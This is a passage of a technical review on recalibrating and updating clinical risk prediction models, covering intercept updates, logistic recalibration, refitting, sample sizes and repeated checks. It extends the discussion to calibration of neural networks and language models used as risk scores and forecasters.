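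A hospital does not know in advance whether the slope or the individual coefficients have changed. Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a sequence of tests for choosing an update. The refitted model always fits the sample best, so each test compares it with a simpler model.

1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the refitted model is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the intercept update. If it is not significantly better, use the intercept update.
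3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with logistic recalibration. If it is not significantly better, use logistic recalibration. If it is, use the refitted model.

Each test compares the likelihood ratio statistic with a cut-off that rises with the number of extra parameters. For a model with p coefficients besides the intercept, refitting estimates p + 1 more parameters than keeping the original model, p more than updating the intercept, and p − 1 more than logistic recalibration. If the original model is right, the hospital changes it only when the first test gives a false positive, which keeps the chance of a needless update near the chosen 5%. In simulations, that chance was 7% or 8% with five events per coefficient and 5% or 6% with twenty.

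Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on three models. The table gives each test statistic with its 5% cut-off in brackets.

| | Indolent prostate cancer | Death after head injury | Serious infection in feverish children |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients | 278 | 822 | 2,019 |
| New patients with the event | 136 | 281 | 223 |
| Event rate, original and new | 20% and 49% | 24% and 34% | 13% and 11% |
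| Calibration intercept | 2.58 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Calibration slope | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| Refitted model against original | 326 (15.5) | 27 (16.9) | 36 (22.4) |
| Refitted model against intercept update | 7.3 (14.1) | 27 (15.5) | 34 (21.0) |
| Refitted model against logistic recalibration | Not needed | 18 (14.1) | 33 (19.7) |
| Choice | Intercept update | Refitting | Refitting |

For prostate cancer, the first test gave a statistic of 326, so large that anyone who ran only that test would have refitted the model. The new intercept alone accounts for about 319 of it, and the seven other coefficients add 7.3, almost exactly what chance would add. Refitting moved the weight of the secondary Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer cells look, from −0.05 to −1.74, and reversed the sign of the weight for the primary grade. Using resampling, Vergouwe and colleagues estimated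 that the refitted model would have a calibration slope of 0.86 in new patients, or 0.76 if it were refitted to only 100 men. The intercept update kept the slope at 1.01.

The head injury model's predictors accounted for the higher death rate, but its predicted risks were too close together. Low-risk patients died less often than predicted and high-risk patients more often. Refitting raised the coefficient for each ten years of age from 0.28 to 0.42 and gave more weight to pupils that did not react to light. This improved the predictions very little, with the AUC going from 0.84 to 0.85 after correction for overfitting. R², a measure of overall fit, was 0.41 for the refitted model and 0.42 for logistic recalibration, which estimates only an intercept and a slope. A statistically significant test therefore does not show that refitting is worthwhile.

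The feverish children came from the same Rotterdam hospital as those used to build the model, and the original model's predicted risks were only slightly too high. Some of the refitted model's weights were still different. The weight for a fast heartbeat rose from −0.05 to 0.48, and the weight for looking ill fell from 0.32 to 0.07. Refitting raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.77 and left R² at 0.19. When Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on smaller samples of these children, it kept the original model 65% of the time.

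In simulated data with five events per coefficient, the average squared difference between the updated and true coefficients was between 5 and 33 times as large after refitting as after the closed testing procedure. The starting model was already correct in these simulations, so they show how much error needless refitting adds, but not how well the procedure detects a real change.

The procedure can also miss an error in the intercept. Suppose a model has 12 coefficients and only its intercept is wrong, by enough to give a statistic of 10 when tested alone, which is strong evidence (p = 0.002). But the first test compares the original model with a fully refitted one, and its cut-off is 22.4. The 12 unneeded coefficients add about 12 to the statistic on average, for a total of about 22, so the hospital would keep the faulty model slightly more than half the time. A hospital that expects a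 shift in the level of risk, for example because it treats sicker patients than the developers did, should test the intercept by itself.

If the tests favor refitting, a hospital can still make some use of the old coefficients. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, first recalibrated a model and then re-estimated each coefficient with a penalty on large changes from its recalibrated value, which improved calibration.

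Van Calster and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether a pregnancy that doctors cannot see on ultrasound has failed, is developing normally or is growing outside the womb. For this model, an intercept update estimates two numbers, logistic recalibration six and refitting eight, so recalibrating is almost as demanding as refitting. The tests selected refitting, although recalibration had already improved the model greatly. They recommend refitting models with three or more outcomes only when there are many patients with each outcome.

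### Models that needed more than a new intercept

*A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk* describes a test of a pneumonia model on 809 injured Dutch patients, 86 of whom (10.6%) developed pneumonia. The model had been built on 9,721 patients in Memphis. Its calibration slope stayed at about 0.6 after the intercept update.

Much of the error in the average probably came from counting a different outcome. The Memphis model predicts pneumonia linked to mechanical ventilation, while the Dutch team counted any pneumonia that began in hospital. Only 6.2% of their patients had ventilator-associated pneumonia, close to the 6.4% that the model predicted. The new intercept therefore adapted the model to a broader outcome.

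The Dutch team next refitted the model. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.84 and the Brier score improved from 0.089 to 0.087, both measured on the patients used for refitting. Some of the new coefficients were unusable. None of the 23 patients with a penetrating injury, such as a stab wound, developed pneumonia, so the regression could not estimate a coefficient for that predictor. Emergency abdominal surgery multiplied the odds of pneumonia by 6.5 in the Memphis model but by 0.42 in the refitted model (95% interval 0.09 to 1.58). The effect was probably smaller in the Netherlands, but 26 operations were too few to tell whether surgery raised or lowered the risk. The team did not try logistic recalibration, which would have corrected the level and spread of the predicted risks while keeping what was learned about each predictor from the 9,721 patients.

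Van Calster and colleagues report a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 for the coronary disease model that overestimated risk in Innsbruck. A new intercept alone would have corrected the average overestimation but left the predicted risks too far apart. With a slope of 0.63 and accurate predictions at 50%, patients with predicted risks of 20% and 80% have actual risks of about 30% and 70%. The researchers refitted the model, and calibration improved. They had 4,888 patients, about 2,150 of them with the disease, so overfitting was a small concern. The published case does not compare the refitted model with logistic recalibration, which might have done nearly as well.

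Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, applied the older Appelt model to 580 lung cancer patients, 178 of whom developed this lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The model greatly underestimated the patients' risk. Updating the intercept raised it by 3.0 and left the calibration slope at 0.62. Logistic recalibration corrected the slope, but the AUC remained 0.63.

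The study's reported calibration intercept of 1.80 comes from a regression that also estimates the slope, but readers could easily mistake it for the correction to use when updating only the intercept. A hospital that added 1.80 to the model's intercept and changed nothing else would have made little more than half the correction it needed.

Chen and colleagues then built a new local model with nine predictors, which had an AUC of 0.71 in the same patients. At a second hospital, with 100 patients and 25 events, the AUC was 0.72 and the slope 1.13, but the intercept was −1.04, so a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had a real risk of about 26%. The local model still needed an intercept update at the second hospital, although the size of the error is uncertain with only 25 events.

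### Updates that restored calibration but added little

In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) used records from Kenyan public hospitals to update four models that predict whether a child will die in hospital. One of the models, RISC-Malawi, covers children with pneumonia. In Malawi 3.2% of the children had died, compared with 8.1% of the 30,343 Kenyan children used for the update. The calibration intercept was 0.81 and the slope 1.04, so nearly all of the error came from predicted risks that were too low overall.

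After logistic recalibration, Ogero and colleagues tested the model on 20,326 children admitted in later years, 9.6% of whom died. The intercept was 0.13 and the slope 1.08. They concluded that none of the four models met the standard of perfect calibration and that the remaining error could be harmful. That standard is severe, because no updated model will have an intercept of exactly 0 in new patients. Children with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 20% if the intercept is 0.81, and 11% if it is 0.13. The update removed most of the error, and the rest probably reflects a change in the patients, since the share with severely low blood oxygen had risen from 13% to 24%.

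Among the 1,120 children to whom all four models applied, no model had a much higher net benefit than treating every child as high-risk or treating none as high-risk. RISC-Malawi had a slight advantage at thresholds between 20% and 40%. Its AUC in the later patients was 0.75, and recalibration could not raise it. The sample is also small for measuring differences in net benefit.

In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report results before and after updating only the intercept. Their model predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, have medium or large bulges in the arteries of the heart. They had oversampled the training data until 49% of the children had these bulges, compared with an actual rate of 2.4%. At a second hospital, 43 of 443 children (9.7%) had them.

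| Measure at the second hospital | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.241 | 0.089 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The Brier score fell by almost two thirds, mainly because the update undid the effect of the oversampling. But predicting 9.7% for every child would give a score of 0.088, slightly better than the updated model's. Predicted risks above 20% were still too high. The model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one only at thresholds from 7% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues updated and tested the model on the same 443 children, so even these results are probably optimistic.

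Other updates correct errors that may not exist. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for in-hospital mortality*, tested a model for patients with COPD flare-ups on 1,431 people at another hospital. The calibration intercept was 0.06 and the slope 0.88. Logistic recalibration brought both to their ideal values and lowered the Brier score from 0.0250 to 0.0248. Among the patients used to build the model, 2.6% had died. At that rate, the new hospital would have had about 37 deaths, and the intercept's standard error would have been at least 0.16. An intercept of 0.06 could easily be due to chance, so the update may have made predictions for later patients slightly worse.

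### How many events each update needs

The number of events matters more than the number of patients. When most patients have the event, the number without it matters instead. An intercept update with 50 to 60 events has a standard error of 0.15, which is small enough to correct a large error such as RISC-Malawi's 0.81 but too large to improve a model whose intercept is off by 0.1. Ma and colleagues needed about 160 to 225 events to bring the intercept and slope close to their ideal values in at least 92% of samples.

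Logistic recalibration can require about 200 events to reach the same precision if the model ranks people poorly. Some samples are too small for any update. Ebrahim tried updates on samples of 100 or 500 local patients and counted an update as failed if everyone in the sample had the same outcome. At an event rate of 3%, about one in 20 samples of 100 patients contains no events.

No fixed number of events per coefficient makes refitting safe. The prostate cancer and fever examples both had about 19 events per coefficient, but the expected calibration slopes of the refitted models were 0.86 and 0.94. The head injury example had 35, and its slope was 0.96. Twenty events per coefficient is therefore closer to a minimum than to an ample number.

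A hospital can calculate how many patients its own model needs instead of using these rough figures. Ogero and colleagues used formulas by Riley and colleagues to calculate that RISC-Malawi required at least 1,619 patients. Riley and colleagues have since extended this work into a general framework for developing or updating a model, which *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) cites.

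A study can meet its calculated minimum sample size and still give an imprecise result. Zhang and colleagues calculated that they needed 330 children with 33 events, and they had 443 with 43. After the update, the 95% interval for the observed-to-expected ratio ran from 0.66 to 1.53, so the actual number of events in similar patients could be about a third lower than predicted or about 50% higher.

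### Updating more than once

A hospital that keeps using a model will have to check it again, but few seem to have made even a first check. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that only 27% had been externally validated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that little evidence or guidance exists on repeated updating and that frequent updates can introduce new biases, for example when treatment prompted by the model has lowered the event rate.

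Frequent updates also add noise, because each new estimate of the intercept has chance error. Updating only when the model's error is clearly larger than the standard error avoids most of this noise.

Repeated calibration tests need a stricter significance level than a single test. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) reports simulations in which a correct model was tested ten times. The model failed at least once in 21% of simulations when each test used the 5% level, and in 3% when each used the 0.5% level. The stricter level makes real drift harder to detect, so a clinic with few events should check less often and use more patients each time.

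*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which covers models of borrowers' default risk, treats errors in level and slope separately. When the level of the predictions moves outside a set tolerance, the team updates the intercept. When the slope falls too low, the team reviews how the score relates to the outcome. Across six versions of one model, the alarm for the level went off every time, while an alarm for the slope, with the same boundary for all versions, went off once. The same approach would suit a hospital, since a wrong level is common and easy to correct, while a falling slope may mean that the predictors have lost some of their value.

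Ma and colleagues advise checking their score at each new survey, every two years, and after any change in the questions, sampling or timing. They would set the acceptable error in advance, based on the decision the score is used for.

### Choosing an update

A hospital with a published model and its own records could proceed as follows.

1. Check the inputs, the definition of the outcome and the treatment that patients received. A missing laboratory result calls for a repair to the data. If the model has prompted effective treatment, a lower event rate is no reason to lower the intercept.
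2. Collect recent patients whose outcomes are known, without selecting them by outcome. Count those with the event and those without it, and use the smaller number in the steps below.
3. Calculate the calibration intercept with the slope fixed at 1, then the slope, each with a 95% interval. Draw the calibration curve. If the intervals are narrow and close to 0 and 1, keep the model as it is. If they are too wide to settle the matter, collect more patients.
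4. If the intercept is clearly wrong and the slope is compatible with 1, update the intercept. About 50 events will do for an error near 1 on the log-odds scale. For an error of 0.2 or 0.3, wait for about 200.
5. If the slope is clearly wrong too, use logistic recalibration, with at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more if the AUC is below 0.7.
6. Consider refitting if the curve is still bent or the ranking is poor, and if there are well over 20 events per coefficient. Run the closed testing procedure, and shrink the new coefficients towards the recalibrated ones. Prefer logistic recalibration if refitting barely improves the AUC or Brier score after correction for overfitting.
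7. Test the updated model on patients who played no part in the update, such as the next year's admissions. At the thresholds that doctors would use, compare its net benefit with treating everyone and treating no one. If it is no better, look for another model.
8. Set the date of the next check, the tolerance for error and the level of significance before seeing the new data.

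## Experiments on neural networks and language models

Machine-learning researchers have also found that a model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. Their best-known correction, temperature scaling, changes the slope but not the intercept. It suits a network whose probabilities are too extreme, but it can fail when the average probability is too high or too low, which is common when language models estimate risks.

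### Overconfident image classifiers in 2017

In 2005, researchers reported that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this was no longer true of the larger networks in use by then. They trained networks to sort photographs into categories by assigning each category a probability. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its answer. Calibration here means that, among answers given with the same confidence, the confidence matches the share that are right.

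On a set of photographs in 100 categories, a 5-layer network of an older design had an expected calibration error of 4.9%. A 110-layer network labelled more pictures correctly, but its calibration error was 16.5% because its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because a large network that already labels nearly every training picture correctly can improve its training score further only by becoming more confident. In one run, the share of new pictures a network mislabelled fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for the new pictures got worse.

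Their recommended correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. Researchers choose T using labelled pictures that the network was not trained on. The table shows the results for the 110-layer network, with T chosen using 5,000 such pictures.

| Correction | Numbers to estimate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% |
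| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.3% |
| A weight and a constant for each category | 200 | 1.3% |
| A full matrix of weights, plus constants | 10,100 | 25.5% |

The largest correction overfitted and left the network worse than before, much as refitting a risk model on too few patients can.

### Why a temperature cannot correct the average

For a yes-or-no outcome, the network has a score z₁ for "yes" and a score z₀ for "no". Its original log-odds are z₁ − z₀, and after temperature scaling they are

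ln(p/(1 − p)) = z₁/T − z₀/T
= (1/T) × (z₁ − z₀) + 0.

Temperature scaling sets the slope to 1/T and the intercept to zero, so a prediction of 50% stays at 50% at any temperature. A T above 1 moves all other predictions towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. This can change the average prediction, but there may be no temperature at which it matches the observed event rate.

Model B from the earlier examples predicts 184 events among 1,000 people, and 100 occur. A temperature below 1 lowers its two smaller risks but raises the high group's 62.5%. No temperature brings the predicted total below about 128, while adding −0.92 to the log-odds corrects it exactly. Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning papers call Platt scaling, can both rescale and shift the log-odds.

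### Click prediction at Facebook

Advertising systems need a correct intercept because, when advertisers pay per click, the expected income from showing an ad is the bid multiplied by the probability of a click. He, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook*, describe a system that served over 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. Because clicks are rare, they trained the model on a sample that left out many of the non-clicks. This inflated the predicted odds, so they had to correct the probabilities for the sampling before using them in bidding.

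Without this correction, the wrong ad could win the auction. For example, suppose one advertiser bids $1 on an ad with a 1% chance of a click, and another bids $0.50 on an ad with a 3% chance. The second ad is worth more per showing, 1.5 cents against 1 cent. If training had kept only one in 100 non-clicks, the model would predict about 50% and 76%. The ads would then seem to be worth 50 cents and 38 cents, so the first would win, and this error would not affect the AUC.

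Shifting the intercept can also correct a small remaining error in the average prediction. Youdao's *Avazu CTR Prediction* (2015) describes an entry in a click prediction contest. It takes the log-odds of the average predicted click rate, minus the log-odds of the average observed rate, and subtracts the result from every prediction's log-odds. Using only the averages is a shortcut that corrects too little when predictions vary widely. The two averages in the contest differed only slightly, so the shortcut probably did little harm.

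### Language models as risk scores

A language model is a neural network that estimates the probability of each possible next word in a text. To use one as a risk model, researchers describe a person in words and ask the model a question about that person. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) did this with 17 language models and American census data in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. In their main task, the models used ten characteristics, such as age and place of birth, to estimate whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. None of the models had been trained for the task.

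They obtained the probabilities in two ways. In the first, they posed a multiple-choice question with answers A and B, divided the probability of one letter as the next word by the sum of the probabilities of both letters, and averaged the result over the two orders of the answers. In the second, they asked for the probability as a number between 0 and 1.

The table gives results on 160,000 people for some of the models. "Tuned" means the developer had trained the model further to follow instructions, and "base" means it had not. The last two rows show conventional models fitted to 1.5 million people.

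| Model | AUC, multiple choice | Calibration error, multiple choice | AUC, stated number | Calibration error, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
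| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | | |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | | |

When asked multiple-choice questions, most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but all of them had much larger calibration errors. GPT-4o mini had a Brier score of 0.24. About 37% of people earned more than $50,000, so predicting 37% for everyone would have scored slightly better, at 0.23.

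The base models' multiple-choice probabilities clustered too close to 50%. After instruction tuning, they were often close to 0% or 100%, even when the description gave too little information to justify such confidence. Asking the tuned models to state the probability as a number usually improved their calibration and slightly lowered their AUC. With this method, GPT-4o mini's calibration error fell to 0.05, close to logistic regression's 0.03.

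Some errors also differed between groups. The tuned Mixtral model's scores for Black people were on average 0.17 lower than its scores for Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Updating a single intercept for everyone would not remove that gap.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 31 data sets from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. The median AUC was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.71 for a small Llama model, and the median calibration errors were 0.24 and 0.17. Many calibration curves lay almost entirely above or below the diagonal, so the predictions were consistently too low or too high. An intercept update is the natural correction for that pattern, but Ren and colleagues did not test one.

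They also had the models predict other columns of the same data sets. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between data sets, and the rest was between outcomes within a data set. A language model that predicts one outcome well in a hospital's records may therefore predict another badly.

### Newer models and medical outcomes

According to *CURA* (2026), most studies of clinical language models concentrate on discrimination and pay little attention to calibration. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) report both in *MedJev*, for a language model of the same name that returns a probability directly instead of writing an answer. They tested it on American hospital records without training it on the outcomes, then applied logistic recalibration using labelled patients from the same database.

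| Outcome | Event rate | AUC | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.286 | 0.007 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.191 | 0.027 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.272 | 0.024 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.147 | 0.041 |

For death in hospital, MedJev's average prediction was 31.2%, twelve times the actual rate. Its AUC was still at least as high as that of XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 local patients (0.902). However, the developers had adapted the model on clinical notes from the same database, which could inflate its AUC if the notes included those of test patients.

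Lee and colleagues report that 50 labelled patients were enough to cut the calibration error for death to about 0.03. A random sample of 50 would include about one death, and predicting a risk of zero for everyone would give an error of 0.026. The result shows that the correction removed a large overestimate, but it doesn't show that the corrected risks were useful. The error of 0.007 in the table probably required more than 200 patients, since with 200 the errors across the outcomes ranged from 0.014 to 0.064.

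MedJev was well calibrated on medical knowledge but not on patients. Its calibration error was between 0.03 and 0.06 on three sets of exam questions and case descriptions. A temperature fitted to one set of exam questions increased the error on a fourth set, on diagnosis, from 0.071 to 0.112.

The wording of a prompt can shift the overall level of a language model's predicted risks as much as a change of population can. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. The test covered 5,666 records across 11 kinds of cancer, and 16% of the patients died. Some prompts contained only the patient's discharge summary, and others added the summaries and outcomes of five earlier patients.

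| Prompt | AUC | Predicted to die | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone, original wording | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% |
| Summary alone, new wording | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| With five random patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |
| With five similar patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |
| Summary alone, new wording, fitted cut-off | 0.858 | 9% | 86.5% |

Adding examples improved accuracy but worsened the ranking. The examples mostly made the model predict death less often, and its answers followed the number of deaths among the example patients. Fitting one cut-off per cancer to labelled patients gave better accuracy than either kind of example and kept the better ranking the model had without examples.

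Predicting that everyone would survive would have been right 83.6% of the time, so the accuracy of the prompts with examples was not impressive. Their Brier scores of about 0.144 were also worse than the score of roughly 0.13 from predicting each patient's risk as the death rate for their cancer. The fitted cut-off maximises accuracy, which implies a risk threshold of 50%, but a team deciding whether to talk to a patient about supportive care would probably want to act at a much lower risk.

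*DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system whose risk predictor gave an average risk of 21.3%, but 6.0% of people developed the disease. Logistic recalibration lowered the average prediction to 6.0%. The AUC was 0.737 and the Brier score was 0.054, only slightly better than the 0.056 from predicting 6% for everyone. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) reports that the same correction improved calibration in all three cancer survival networks tested. It recommends checking calibration at several time horizons before clinical use, since a correction at one horizon may not hold at another.

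*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested whether a network's recalibration still works on patients from a different database. The network predicts death in intensive care, and training on balanced data had made its predicted risks too high. After recalibration, the calibration slope was between 0.90 and 0.98 on test patients from the original database. On patients from the other database, the average predicted risk was still nearly right, with a calibration intercept of −0.08, but the slope was 0.72, so a further intercept update would not have helped. The network's net benefit was nearly the same as that of gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, at thresholds from 5% to 50%.

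### Judging hypotheses and forecasting events

Leading commercial models can also rank well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of earlier experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for instance that a drug makes a certain gene more active. They then recalibrated each model with an intercept and a slope, which they fitted on half of the 2,000 test cases in each field and tested on the other half. Ibis0 is an open model they had trained on 96,000 such cases.

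| Model | AUC | Calibration error, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.260, 0.024 | 0.288, 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.239, 0.031 | 0.277, 0.200 |
| Ibis0 (classifier version) | 0.820 | 0.066, 0.021 | 0.177, 0.171 |

Before recalibration, both commercial models had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Recalibrating with two fitted parameters closed about 70% of the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Ibis0. The rest comes from a difference in how well the models rank cases, which recalibration barely changed.

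The commercial models' probabilities were mostly too low. Part of the reason may be that Igoe and colleagues selected the cases so that half of the hypotheses were true, which is not the rate in the source data. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but worsened their ranking of the hypotheses. A correction fitted to these balanced cases would make the probabilities too high in a laboratory where fewer than half of the hypotheses are true.

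Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained an open language model to forecast news events, using 7,076 questions with known outcomes and a proper score as the reward. On 965 new questions, training on the Brier score reduced the model's calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057 and improved its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. The AUC rose only from 0.725 to 0.751, so much of the gain in Brier score may have come from better calibration. The comparison did not include simple recalibration, which might have achieved part of that gain with far less computation.

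Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, without news or other context. On questions that closed after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always predicting the overall rate of "yes" outcomes. Three of the four had training data that ran past the start of that period, so they may have learned some of the answers.

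Forecasting models often give probabilities too close to 50%, and moving them further away can help. Among several ways of combining and adjusting forecasts, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports the lowest Brier score from applying a slope correction to the average forecast. But a slope that suits one system may not suit another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied every log-odds by a factor of 1.73, fixed in advance, which turns 60% into 67% and 30% into 19%. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

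The level can also vary with the source of the questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits a shared slope and intercept plus a small extra constant for each of nine sources, much as ACCEPT 3.0 has a constant for each country. Its test results may be too favourable, because the data used to fit the correction included other forecasts of the question being tested.

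### From test data to patients

Most of these studies took the labelled cases for the correction from the same source as the test cases. Their large reductions in error are therefore a reasonable guide to what a hospital could expect at first if it recalibrated a language model on its own recent patients and had enough events. They are weaker evidence of how the corrected model would perform at other hospitals. The studies of MedJev, of the cancer patients and of the intensive care network all used MIMIC-IV, a database from a single American hospital, so their agreement counts for less than three independent results would.

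None of these tests measures what happens when doctors act on the predictions, which can change patients' outcomes. The benchmarks also rarely include a decision threshold, so a lower calibration error on them does not establish that patients would be better off.

Unlike a published equation, a language model can also change while in use, because companies withdraw old versions and replace them. In Zhan and colleagues' test, rewording the prompt alone cut the share of patients predicted to die from 69% to 36%, so an intercept fitted under the first prompt would have been badly wrong under the second. A hospital would need to keep the model version, the prompt and any examples fixed, and recheck calibration on labelled patients whenever one of them changes.
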